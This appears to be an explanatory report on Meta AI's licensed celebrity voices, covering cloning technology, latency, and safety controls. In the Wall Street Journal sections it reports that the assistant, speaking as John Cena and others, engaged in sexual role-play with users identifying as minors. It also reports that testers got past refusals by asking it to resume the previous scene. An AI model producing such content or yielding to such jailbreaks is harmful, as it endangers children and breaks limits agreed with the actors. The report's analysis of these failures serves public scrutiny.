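Old films would give Meta plenty of Dench's speech, but mixed with music, footsteps and other actors' voices. A model trained on such clips may reproduce some of the noise. Film dialogue is also a poor guide to how someone would read a weather forecast. In a studio, Meta can ask for the material it lacks and have the actor repeat a line that came out badly.

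### Voicebox

Meta's researchers published Voicebox, one of the best-known systems for zero-shot cloning, in June 2023, fifteen months before the five voices. They trained it mostly by hiding part of a recording and having the model predict the missing audio from the transcript and the sound on either side. To do this well, the model has to match the voice, pace and even background noise of the surrounding audio.

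Voice cloning is a special case of the same task. The user supplies a short sample with its transcript and adds the new sentence to the end of the text, and the model fills in the missing audio. Meta said two seconds of sample speech could be enough. The model could also remove a dog's bark from a recording or replace a misspoken word, since both involve deleting some audio and filling the gap.

Voicebox fills the gap with a method called flow matching. The researchers start with random noise, x₀, and a real piece of speech, x₁, and mix them in varying proportions. Leaving out a small constant, the mixture at time t is

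xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

where t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is clean speech. The model sees the mixture, the text and the surrounding audio, and learns to predict the direction from noise to speech, x₁ − x₀. To generate a new sentence, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a series of small steps. A separate component decides beforehand how long each phoneme should last.

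Voicebox works on all parts of a sentence at the same time, so it needs fewer steps than a model that produces speech one short piece after another. The researchers reported that it was up to twenty times faster than VALL-E, a Microsoft system that works piece by piece.

Meta's researchers trained an English version of Voicebox on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a second version on 50,000 hours in six languages. In the main English test, Voicebox cloned voices from samples of about three seconds. A speech recogniser transcribed the results and got 1.9 percent of the words wrong, compared with 5.9 percent for VALL-E. Voicebox scored 0.681 and VALL-E 0.580 on a measure of how closely the cloned voice resembled the speaker's.

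These were strong results for 2023, but the speakers were people reading audiobooks, and the test did not involve recognising celebrities or listening to jokes. Meta withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse, and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. By the end of the year it had announced a successor, Audiobox. Even if SlashGear was right about the connection to Voicebox, the five actors' voices may have come from a later model in the same line.

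### The speech system in the Llama 3 paper

In July 2024, two months before Connect, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper on the language models behind Meta AI. One chapter describes speech experiments in which the researchers handled listening and speaking quite differently.

To handle spoken input, they attached a speech encoder to the language model. They trained the encoder on about 15 million hours of unlabelled speech, then trained the combined system on transcribed and translated recordings, including 230,000 hours of transcribed speech in 34 languages. They also used Voicebox to turn written prompts into 25,000 hours of speech. The encoder passes its output to the language model in a form the model can process like text, so the system doesn't need to write a transcript first. On a widely used test with difficult audiobook recordings, the largest version they tried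 got 3.1 percent of words wrong, compared with 4.9 percent for OpenAI's Whisper.

Llama 3 still answered in text, which a separate text-to-speech system read aloud. The researchers improved two parts of that system by giving them Llama 3's internal representation of the sentence, which carries information about its meaning.

The text normalisation step turned "6 min." into "six minutes". The right reading depends heavily on context. "123" can be a quantity or three separate digits, and "St." can mean a saint or a street. The task is harder in a live conversation because the software has to start speaking before the language model has finished the sentence. With only three tokens of upcoming text, a standard model produced the right form 73.6 percent of the time. Adding information from Llama 3 raised this to 90.7 percent, which was higher than the standard model's 88.0 percent with the whole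 sentence available.

Prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech. For each phoneme, the researchers' prosody model predicts a duration, an average pitch and a pitch range. They trained it on 50,000 hours of studio recordings by professional voice actors. Listeners preferred the version that used Llama 3 to a comparable streaming system without it in 60 percent of comparisons, and to a system that had access to the full sentence in 63.6 percent.

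The speech chapter covers how to pronounce and pace a generated answer, and does not describe cloning a named person. It does show that shortly before the launch Meta was working on how to read unfinished text aloud as if the speaker understood it, which a celebrity assistant has to do. It also shows that Meta already had access to an enormous quantity of professional studio speech, which the celebrity recordings could build on.

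### Measuring a voice

Engineers use several measures to judge these systems, and a good score on one can hide a poor score on another.

Word error rate counts the mistakes in a transcript. If S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct text, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "boil the egg for six minutes" and the software writes "boil an egg for six minutes", it has made one error in six words, an error rate of about 17 percent. DataNorth reported that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Muse Voice Transcribe had an error rate of 3.1 percent and a competitor, Cartesia's Ink-2, had 3.4 percent.

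Researchers use the same formula to test synthetic speech. They run the audio through a recogniser and check whether the words come back correctly, as Meta did with Voicebox. A low error rate means that the speech is clear, but not that it sounds like anyone in particular. In the Voicebox test, the real recordings had a slightly higher error rate than the clones. People mumble, and software trained on many speakers tends to use more standard pronunciation, which can be a loss for a celebrity voice.

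Speaker similarity comes from the embeddings described above. The researchers convert the clone and a real recording into two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. The score is not a percentage of likeness, and even two genuine recordings of the same person usually score well below 1 because people never say things in exactly the same way twice. The score also depends on which speaker encoder the researchers used. The voice-recognition company in David Greene's lawsuit against Google used its own scale, so its score is not comparable with Voicebox's 0.681.

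By 2025 the best systems had reached the level of real recordings on both of these measures. Alibaba's researchers reported that CosyVoice 3, which clones a voice from a short sample, had an English word error rate of around 2 percent and a similarity of around 0.7. Real recordings of the same speakers scored 2.1 percent and 0.73 on that test. Further training to reduce the model's errors made the speech clearer but slightly lowered the similarity, so improving clarity can reduce likeness even in a very good system.

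Listener ratings cover what the automatic measures miss. In a typical test, people rate clips from 1 to 5 and the researchers publish the average, known as the mean opinion score. The scores depend on who is listening and what else they heard in the session, so a 4.2 in one paper may be no better than a 4.0 in another. Tests in which listeners choose the better of two clips, like the one in the Llama 3 paper, reduce this problem. Neither kind usually measures whether listeners can name the actor, which is what Meta would have cared about most. A clone could score well on all these tests and still go unrecognised. At Connect, Andrew Tarantola didn't recognise Awkwafina's clone at first.

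### Where the time goes

Latency is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the assistant's reply. NVIDIA's *What end-to-end latency should I target for a conversational voice agent* (2026) puts the limit for a natural conversation at about one second. Delays of up to 300 to 500 milliseconds feel immediate, and people accept 500 to 1,000 milliseconds from an assistant that seems to be thinking. Longer delays interrupt the conversation. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, reports about 0.79 seconds for its own cascade when it serves one conversation at a time.

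A cascade can only reach such a figure by streaming, meaning that each program starts before the previous one has finished. The recogniser transcribes while the user is still talking. The language model passes on its first words as soon as it generates them, and the text-to-speech software speaks them while the model generates the rest of the answer.

The table below is an illustration that combines figures from different companies' products and does not describe Meta's system. Muse Voice Transcribe finishes its transcript 0.16 seconds after the speaker stops, according to DataNorth. A technology blog, tianpan.co (2026), gives 100 to 200 milliseconds as the target for text-to-speech to produce its first sound, and the table uses the midpoint, 0.15 seconds. Subtracting both from NVIDIA's total leaves 0.48 seconds for the language model to begin its answer and for any delay between programs.

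The right-hand column shows what would happen if the language model and the text-to-speech software each had to finish before the next step could start. It assumes a 75-word answer, which takes half a minute to say aloud. It also assumes that the language model needs one more second to write the rest of the answer and that the speech software works ten times faster than real time.

| Stage | With streaming | Without streaming |
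|---|---|---|
| Recogniser finishes the transcript | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| Language model begins its answer | 0.48 s | 0.48 s |
| Language model writes the rest | During playback | 1.00 s |
| Text-to-speech before the first sound | 0.15 s | 3.00 s |
| Delay the user notices | 0.79 s | 4.64 s |

Streaming saves almost four seconds here, and more when the answer is longer. A 150-word answer would take about 8.6 seconds to arrive without streaming, while the delay with streaming would stay at 0.79 seconds. The assumed speeds could easily be off by a factor of two, but without streaming the user would still wait in silence after the system had begun writing the answer.

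Real delays vary more than this. *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), by the communications company Twilio, separates the basic delay of the cascade from the extra time an assistant needs for complex reasoning or for using another program. Meta AI's web searches would add the second kind of delay. The assistant might answer a question about eggs in under a second but take noticeably longer to answer one about last night's football.

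Speed also makes a good performance harder. A human actor reads to the end of a line before deciding how to say it, but streaming software has to start speaking when it has only the first few words, so it may give away a punchline or read a question as a statement. This matters more for Keegan-Michael Key's voice, because his comedy relies on timing, than for a generic voice giving directions.

### Systems that listen while they speak

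A cascade handles conversation in turns. The user speaks, the software decides that the user has finished, and the assistant replies. The software can allow interruptions by keeping the microphone on and stopping playback when it picks up speech, but a user who says "mm-hm" to show they are following may cut the assistant off.

Full-duplex speech systems process incoming sound and produce outgoing sound at the same time, usually within a single model, so the conversation doesn't need strict turns. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Voicechat*, for example, replaces the recogniser, language model and text-to-speech program with one network of 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

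Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, is a well-documented system of this type. According to jc-aiwiki's *Kyutai Labs Moshi README* (2026), a component called Mimi compresses speech into 12.5 packets a second, each covering 80 milliseconds. The compressed stream uses 1.1 kilobits a second, or 88 bits per packet. Uncompressed audio of the same quality would need about 350 times as much data, assuming the usual 16 bits per sample. At this size, a language model can predict the next packet of sound much as it would predict the next piece of text.

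Moshi keeps two such streams, one for the user and one for itself. At each step it takes in the user's latest packet and produces its own next packet, which may be silence. It also predicts the text of its upcoming speech, which Kyutai calls an inner monologue. In practice the delay is about 200 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of the NVIDIA cascade's.

That speed comes partly from Moshi's modest size of 7 billion parameters. A larger model would give better answers but might not produce each packet in time. OpenAI deals with this in GPT-Live, its third-generation voice system, by dividing the work. A full-duplex voice model handles the conversation. When a question needs deeper reasoning, it calls a stronger model, such as GPT-5.5, on a separate path and can keep talking in the meantime. OpenAI has also removed the separate program that detected the end of a turn.

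Meta has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 it gave Meta AI a new form of voice conversation that let users interrupt, change the subject or switch languages, as TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026) reported. In November it added speech to the Muse agent, using a model called Muse Realtime Voice.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026) that the new model, Muse Realtime Voice, generates words and their delivery together. A second model, Muse Realtime Avatar, uses the same data stream to create an animated figure's expressions, lip movements and gestures, which keeps the picture in time with the sound. In a cascade, the text-to-speech software receives only the text and has to infer the tone, whereas Muse Realtime Voice can generate a joke and a joking delivery at once.

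Meta says Muse produces its first sound and picture about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking. This is slightly slower than NVIDIA's cascade, but NVIDIA's figure covers only sound, and generating a face takes time too. According to tianpan.co, Tavus's Phoenix-4, a commercial system for animating faces, has a latency of around 600 milliseconds, and Anam's CARA-3, another such system, has a median of 180. Muse produces video at 25 frames a second, so it has only 40 milliseconds for each frame.

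Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* says that users can interrupt Muse and that the avatar reacts while they talk, but it does not call the system full-duplex. Interruption alone wouldn't show that it is, since a cascade can also be interrupted. However, an avatar that reacts during the user's speech must be processing the sound as it arrives.

### Keeping the voice and checking the words

The cascade suits a company that has paid for a particular actor's voice, because the text-to-speech program contains the voice and no other part depends on it. Meta could replace the language model with a better one without changing how Kristen Bell's voice sounds. It could also add a sixth actor, or withdraw one whose licence had ended, without changing the language model. Engineers can also test the voice on a fixed list of sentences and expect similar results in use.

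In a full-duplex model, the network that chooses the words also produces the sound. Engineers have to keep the voice steady over a whole conversation while the model reacts to another person's speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o also generated speech directly. In an August 2024 safety report, OpenAI disclosed that the model had, on rare occasions during testing, begun to imitate the voice of the person talking to it. OpenAI restricted the product to a few approved voices and added a program that checked whether the output still matched the chosen one. An actor's lawyer would want similar safeguards, because neither side agreed to a voice that starts as John Cena's and drifts towards the user's.

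Full-duplex systems can still use a chosen voice. NVIDIA built PersonaPlex on Moshi's design so that developers could choose both a role and a voice, with a short audio sample setting the voice. The main difficulty was finding suitable training data, because the model needs recordings of conversations with interruptions, pauses and murmurs of agreement, and with each speaker on a separate track. An actor reading a script alone in a booth produces none of this. For a full-duplex version of Dench's voice, Meta might have to record her in conversation with someone, which would capture far more of her own manner than reading a text-to-speech script does.

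The two designs also differ in how easily a company can check what the assistant is about to say. In a cascade, every sentence exists as text before it becomes sound, so a filter can look for insults, dangerous instructions or a subject that the actor's contract excludes, and block the sentence or ask the language model for another. How thorough the check can be depends on how long the company is willing to wait. In the illustration above, holding the sound back until the whole answer was written would add about a second and push the total well past NVIDIA's limit. Checking one sentence at a time is faster, but the assistant may already have read out the first sentence before the filter finds a problem in the second.

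A filter can check the text of Moshi's inner monologue, but that text runs only slightly ahead of the sound. A company could delay the audio to give the filter more time, but it would lose some of the speed that made the design attractive. It could also transcribe the speech as it plays and cut it off when the filter finds a problem, though the user may already have heard the start of the problem passage in a famous person's voice.

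A text filter cannot judge delivery in either system. "Well done" can be a compliment or an insult depending on how someone says it, and text-to-speech software can put the stress in the wrong place even when the words are right. To catch this, Meta would have to check the audio as well as the text, and decide which deliveries Judi Dench would never use.

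## What the assistant said in the actors' voices

Judi Dench could not check the assistant's words or their delivery. She and the other four actors had licensed their voices, but a language model generated what the assistant said in them.

### Coco and the coffee chain

Meta had already run into a mild version of this problem with its 2023 characters. *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady* (Sternlicht, 2023) describes Fortune's tests of several of them shortly before they became widely available. Fortune asked Coco, the dance enthusiast with Charli D'Amelio's face, for its favourite order at Dunkin', the coffee and doughnut chain. Coco answered that it didn't really go to Dunkin' because coffee made it jittery.

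D'Amelio had a multi-year partnership with Dunkin' that had probably paid her millions. Coco also preferred another company's clothes to Social Tourist, the brand D'Amelio founded. It told an investor that it did not use TikTok, where D'Amelio had more than 151 million followers. Tom Brady's character seemed not to recognise the name of Brady's snack line.

Meta probably didn't plan any of this. A language model with no information about D'Amelio's sponsors will make up tastes for a fictional dancer, and a dislike of coffee is as plausible as a fondness for it.

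A Meta representative told Fortune that people should see the celebrities as actors playing AIs, and that the similarities were limited and mostly physical. By that reasoning, D'Amelio's character Coco disliked Dunkin', but D'Amelio herself had said nothing about it. But Vickie Segar, who founded an agency that finds influencers for brands, said a brand would immediately drop an influencer who said she didn't drink its product. Bernie Su, a television writer and producer, said he would be very surprised if a Hollywood production put an actor in that position.

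Meta could have trained Coco to speak well of Dunkin', but that would have given away advertising, which Meta sells. If it had blocked all talk of brands, the characters might have ignored businesses that the celebrities wanted to promote.

The "actors playing AIs" defence relied on the fictional names, which Meta dropped in 2024. Meta offered users John Cena's voice under his own name, so it could no longer attribute an embarrassing remark to a character with a different name.

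### Five places to set a limit

A company that has promised an actor certain limits can try to enforce them in several ways.

| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Engineers reward the model for refusing certain requests | The model learns a tendency, not a fixed rule, and may comply when the request is part of a story |
| Instructions | Hidden text before each conversation tells the model what to avoid | A long conversation can pull the model away from them |
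| Output filter | A second program checks answers before they reach the user | It misses hints and euphemisms, or judges a sentence without the scene around it |
| Age check | The app applies stricter rules to minors' accounts | Children give false birth dates, or the system makes no use of an age that the user mentions in conversation |
| Contract | The company promises to exclude certain uses of the voice | It changes nothing in the software unless engineers build the limit in |

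Training, instructions and a filter can all fail together when a user presents a forbidden request as the next scene of a story, because all three depend on interpreting the text. The age check determines which rules apply, so if it puts a 13-year-old in the wrong group, the other controls may work as designed and still allow an adult conversation.

The contract can make a breach expensive, but usually only after it has happened. An actor cannot see users' private conversations and may first hear of a problem from a journalist.

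### The Wall Street Journal's tests

On 26 April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* reported that Meta AI would take part in sexual role-play with users who said they were children, including in celebrities' licensed voices.

After learning that Meta's own staff were worried about this, the reporters posed as people of different ages in hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and user-built chatbots over several months. When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual scenarios with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. The assistant often worked the user's age into the story.

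The Journal named three of the five actors, Cena, Kristen Bell and Dench, and found that chatbots using the celebrity voices engaged in sexual conversations just as readily as the others. In one test the assistant, speaking as Cena, engaged in a graphic sexual scene with a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. Some chatbots also talked about romantic encounters while playing the actors' film roles, such as Bell's Princess Anna from *Frozen*. The article gives no separate example for Dench and does not mention Awkwafina or Keegan-Michael Key, though their voices presumably read out answers from the same language model. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* also lists Snoop Dogg among the voices, but he was one of the 2023 characters and the Journal did not name him.

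Meta AI often refused a request or tried to move the scene to something innocent, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get round this by asking it to go back to the previous scene, so these safeguards would stop accidents but not a curious teenager.

When a tester asked how the police would react to one scene, the assistant correctly described the conduct as a crime and said it would end Cena's career. The Journal took this as a sign that the chatbots knew the behaviour was wrong. A less dramatic explanation is that the model had learned the law and how to continue a story, but its training had not made it reliably use its knowledge of the law to decide when to stop. Either way, a company can't assume that a model that can state a rule will follow it.

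### What the staff had warned

Meta deliberately loosened its chatbot's rules and made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Before that, according to the Journal's sources, competitors at a 2023 hacking conference had tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much less likely than its rivals to go off script, but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was playing it too safe.

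Staff warned that the exception would give children access to chatbots that would play out sexual fantasies with them, and would let adults do the same with chatbots posing as children. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even if the user said they were 13. Another objected to testing such relationships on young people whose brains were still developing.

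Safety staff asked Meta to stop chatbots from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from any chatbot capable of sexual role-play. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict "companionship" chatbots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives had joined the effort, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from chatbots made by other users. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

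Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, who may have had grudges, though the Journal also cited internal documents. The most important claim, made in the employee's note, is that the assistant would break its rules for a user who said they were 13. The reporters found the same in their tests.

Barring teenagers from user-made chatbots could not protect the five actors, because their voices were part of the Meta AI assistant, which remained open to everyone aged 13 and over. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as available to everyone, with guidelines on what they could produce, but did not mention romantic role-play.

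The actors had asked for protection from this. According to people familiar with the deals, Meta had assured them that it would prevent the use of their voices in sexually explicit discussions. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that the contracts restricted such behaviour, so the product apparently broke at least one agreed limit on the use of the voices.

### Disney and the actors

Disney, which had licensed nothing to Meta, gave the angriest public response. Its spokesman said the company would never have authorised Meta to put Disney characters in inappropriate scenarios and was "very disturbed" that users, particularly minors, might have had access to the material. Disney demanded that Meta stop immediately.

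Bell could license her voice but not Princess Anna, a character Disney owns. When software that sounds like Bell is also presented as Anna, the result is close to an unlicensed performance of the character. A filter for explicit language would not have solved this, since even an innocent conversation as Anna might have used Disney's property without permission. Meta would have needed a separate rule against playing the actors' famous roles.

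A spokesman for Bell declined to comment, and representatives for Cena and Dench did not respond to the Journal. The actors may have had reasons to keep quiet, such as confidentiality clauses or private talks with Meta, so their silence doesn't show whether they were angry or used any right to leave the deal.

### One reply in 5,000

Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but said Meta had still taken further measures to hinder people who wanted to spend hours manipulating its products into extreme uses. Meta estimated that sexual content made up 0.02 percent of the responses users under 18 received from Meta AI and AI Studio over 30 days, Ha (2025) reported for TechCrunch in *Meta’s celebrity-voiced chatbots allegedly engaged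 in sexually explicit conversations with minors*.

The objection is partly fair, because the reporters were trying to make the assistant misbehave. Their hundreds of attempts show that it could misbehave and how little effort that took, but not how often it does so with ordinary users.

Meta's figure, however, is hard to reconcile with the word "hypothetical", because it counts responses to real accounts that Meta had classed as belonging to minors. The figure of 0.02 percent is one response in 5,000. Some of those responses may have been much milder than the scenes in the Journal, but there is no way to know how many without Meta's definition of sexual content.

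The total also depends on the number of users. In May 2025 a group of attorneys general cited the Journal's investigation in a letter to Meta and put the assistant's use at nearly a billion people a month (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of those people was under 18 and that each of these minors received 100 responses in a month. They would have received about a billion responses in total, and 0.02 percent of that is about 200,000. Any other realistic assumptions would also give a large number.

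A percentage of responses doesn't show how many children that would involve. It could be 200,000 children who each received one such response, or 5,000 who each received 40 in long role-plays. The percentage also leaves out children who had registered as adults, unless Meta had identified them.

The figure is least informative about whether the safeguards worked. Roughly speaking,

share of sexual responses = share of requests that invite them × share of those requests the assistant goes along with

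Meta published the share of responses to minors that contained sexual content. That share depends on how often minors' requests invited such content and how often the assistant went along, and the Journal's tests were about the second rate. A figure of 0.02 percent could come from an assistant with good safeguards, if 2 percent of requests invited sexual content and it went along with 1 percent of those. It could also come from an assistant with no safeguards, if only 0.02 percent of requests invited sexual content and it went along every time.

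Meta's own tests later gave some evidence on that number. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a 2026 news report on evidence in a New Mexico lawsuit, described an internal document dated 6 June 2025. The document recorded the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its rules. The product failed 66.8 percent of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8 percent of tests on suicide and self-harm. Testers choose difficult prompts, so these rates don't measure how often the product fails in everyday use, and the tested product may have behaved differently from the assistant teenagers were using. But with failure rates this high, a low rate of sexual responses could mostly reflect how rarely users ask for them.

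Meta's claim that the tests were unrepresentative has another weakness. People who had worked on Meta's AI personas told the Journal that users mainly wanted them for "companionship", often with romantic overtones, although the company had tried to interest users in holiday planning and homework. That describes the personas more than the general assistant, but romantic conversation was evidently common enough that Meta made an exception to its rules to allow it.

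Rare failures are also hard to filter. In the illustration above, a filter that caught 99 percent of the sexual responses would stop 198,000 and miss 2,000. If it also wrongly blocked half a percent of the ordinary responses, it would block about five million, or 25 for every sexual response it caught. The assistant would refuse teenagers' harmless questions about biology or relationships, and a product manager would be tempted to relax the filter. With a celebrity voice, however, a missed response can do more harm than a mistaken refusal, because a recording of one explicit conversation in John Cena's voice can circulate for years, while a user who is wrongly refused can usually ask again.

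### What Meta changed

Meta changed its products after the Journal shared its findings but before the article appeared. Accounts registered to minors could no longer use Meta AI for sexual role-play, because Meta had made a separate version for teenagers that would not go beyond kissing. Meta also sharply restricted explicit audio conversations in the licensed voices. 404 Media reported that Instagram was also blocking minors from AI Studio.

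Meta's restriction on licensed voices suggests that it could have introduced one much earlier. The app has to record which voice a user has chosen in order to play it, so engineers can apply stricter rules when that voice is Dench's or Cena's. Meta promised the actors this protection when it signed them, but tightened it only after reporters tested the voices.

In the days before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual scenarios with users who said they were underage, despite Meta's changes. The new rule depended on the age in the account, so it did not cover children who had used a false birth date to sign up as adults. Adults could still use Meta AI for romantic role-play.

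That August, Reuters reported on Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, which had permitted romantic conversations with children. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) cites the report. Because the guidelines had allowed some of the conduct, the problem looked less like a failure to enforce them.

### The rules for teenagers in late 2026

Meta has since added controls in several rounds. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters and get more information about how their teenagers used AI. They also said Meta used AI to identify likely teenagers who claimed to be adults, and gave them the same protections as other teenagers. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could not turn off the main assistant, though Meta now applied limits modelled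 on the American PG-13 film rating to teenagers' AI conversations.

In January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version with parental controls was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that the suspension also covered people Meta suspected of being teenagers. Teenagers kept their access to Meta AI, the assistant that had spoken as Cena, which Meta said already had age-appropriate protections.

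For the assistant, Meta has relied more on informing parents. In July 2026, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* that it would tell parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their child discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. It was also building a way to alert emergency services when someone seemed at imminent risk.

On 5 October Meta added supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see what subjects their child has asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The list covers the past seven days, and the feature is available worldwide, including in Japan (CoRRiENTE, 2026, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*). Keeping the conversations hidden gives teenagers some privacy, which they may need if they are asking about something they can't discuss at home. But a list of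 subjects may not distinguish a conversation about wrestling from a romantic scene with a wrestler.

### The New Mexico order

A New Mexico court has gone further than Meta's own rules. The state had sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms, and in March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million on 6 August and ordered changes to the products. Most of the case concerned Facebook and Instagram as social networks, but his ruling, published by the New Mexico Courts (2026), includes a short section on chatbots.

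Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. These requirements apply to every voice. They are stricter than the limits on the version of Meta AI that stopped at kissing, because they rule out romance altogether.

Biedscheid also addressed the argument that people were misusing the product. Meta had spent much of the trial showing how often teenagers got around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet the company, he wrote, expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He found that teenagers and others could reasonably be expected to use chatbots mischievously or in ways that harmed themselves. By that standard, Meta could not excuse the Journal's results by saying that the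 testers had pushed the assistant, because real teenagers could be expected to do the same.

Enforcing the ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid thought this was fairly easy for people close to that age, who often have a driving licence and a record of purchases. It is much harder for younger children. He concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from them, even to check their age. But he ordered Meta to treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until they prove otherwise.

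The judge's orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, because it does not recommend strangers or harmful content to teenagers. That distinction is sensible for a social network but less useful for an assistant that answers questions in all three apps. The obligations last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta has said it will appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the measures, according to Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

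Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026) objects to the whole approach but concedes that Meta had proposed many of the measures itself. In it, Mike Masnick argues that judges do not understand the trade-offs in product design, and that ordering a company to add or remove features interferes with speech. He asks readers who like this ruling whether they would trust every other judge with the same power. His objection about design seems weaker for the chatbot ban, which sets a result and lets Meta decide how to achieve it. His objection about speech may be stronger there, because banning certain conversations restricts words more directly than ordering Meta to hide a photograph's like count.

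### The other states

According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the chatbot limits among the most important parts of the ruling. Other states did not get these limits in the settlement that a coalition of 51 attorneys general, including California's, announced on 26 August. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and change how Facebook and Instagram work for minors. Torrez told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, which the settlement lacks. He was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.

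The settlement may not protect Meta from later claims over its assistant. PPC Land reported that the settlement preserves claims from state investigations into certain Meta products, which Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter that is not attached to the judgment. It is not public whether the list includes chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

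## How a familiar voice affects listeners

Meta paid the five actors for their voices in the hope that people would talk more, or differently, to an assistant whose voice they knew. Samantha Wolfe, who teaches technology marketing at New York University, asked when speaking to Marketplace whether recognisable voices would encourage "a different kind of interaction" from the usual short requests.

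For a celebrity voice to work, people have to recognise it, or at least accept that it belongs to the person named on the menu. It must then make them trust the assistant more, follow its suggestions, talk to it for longer or grow attached to it. No published experiment appears to have tested any of this with Meta's five voices, and very few have used famous voices. Researchers have mostly tested the voices of strangers or friends, or invented voices that sound pleasant, so their results may not apply to famous voices such as Judi Dench's.

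### Recognising the speaker

Famous people can be hard to recognise by voice alone. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played recordings of 100 public figures, all speakers of American English, to 1,290 listeners. In each trial, a listener heard a real recording of one public figure and then a second clip, and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The second clip could be another real recording, a clone, a different person of the same gender and a similar age and accent, or a blend of two voices. The clips averaged about twelve seconds.

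Listeners judged a cloned voice and the real speaker to be two different people 41 percent of the time. They made the same mistake with two genuine recordings of one person 31 percent of the time. Tang and Groh made each clone from the second genuine recording, so the ten-percentage-point gap is a reasonable estimate of how much likeness was lost in cloning. The remaining errors occur because people's voices change between interviews.

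Tang and Groh also asked listeners who the first speaker was, offering four names and "I don't know". That clip was always genuine, yet listeners chose the right name in only about 22 percent of trials. Random guesses among the four names would have been right 25 percent of the time, though people who answered "I don't know" weren't guessing. Two thirds of the listeners were between 18 and 34, and some of the public figures may have been unfamiliar to them. Even so, the result makes it seem less surprising that Andrew Tarantola of Digital Trends failed to recognise Awkwafina at Connect. Meta's menu named the actor, so users only had to find the likeness convincing.

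People did much better with clones of ordinary Americans in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs, then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. The median listener said yes for 83 percent of pairs with a clone and a real recording of its owner, 100 percent of pairs with two real recordings of one person, and 11 percent of pairs with two different people who sounded alike.

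The two experiments' results are more similar than they look. Barrington's speakers all recorded themselves through the same web application, which probably made their clips easy to match, while the public figures' recordings came from various interviews and podcasts. In both experiments, the clones scored about 15 percent lower than real recordings (59 versus 69 percent for the public figures, 83 versus 100 percent for the strangers). The comparison is rough because one pair of figures consists of averages and the other of medians.

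Engineers who rely on automatic similarity scores may overestimate how closely a clone matches the real voice. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models against their listeners' answers, and the best model explained 61 percent of the explainable variation. All eleven overestimated the similarity of synthetic speech. Listeners accepted high-scoring synthetic clips as the same person less often than the results for real recordings would predict.

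Meta's clones may have been better than the ones in these experiments, which came from very short samples and not from studio sessions.

### Telling real speech from synthetic

A Meta AI user who picks John Cena's voice from a menu knows that Cena isn't really speaking. People's ability to spot synthetic speech matters more when someone shares a recording outside the app. Someone who hears an embarrassing clip might believe that Cena said it, or might dismiss a real recording of him as fake.

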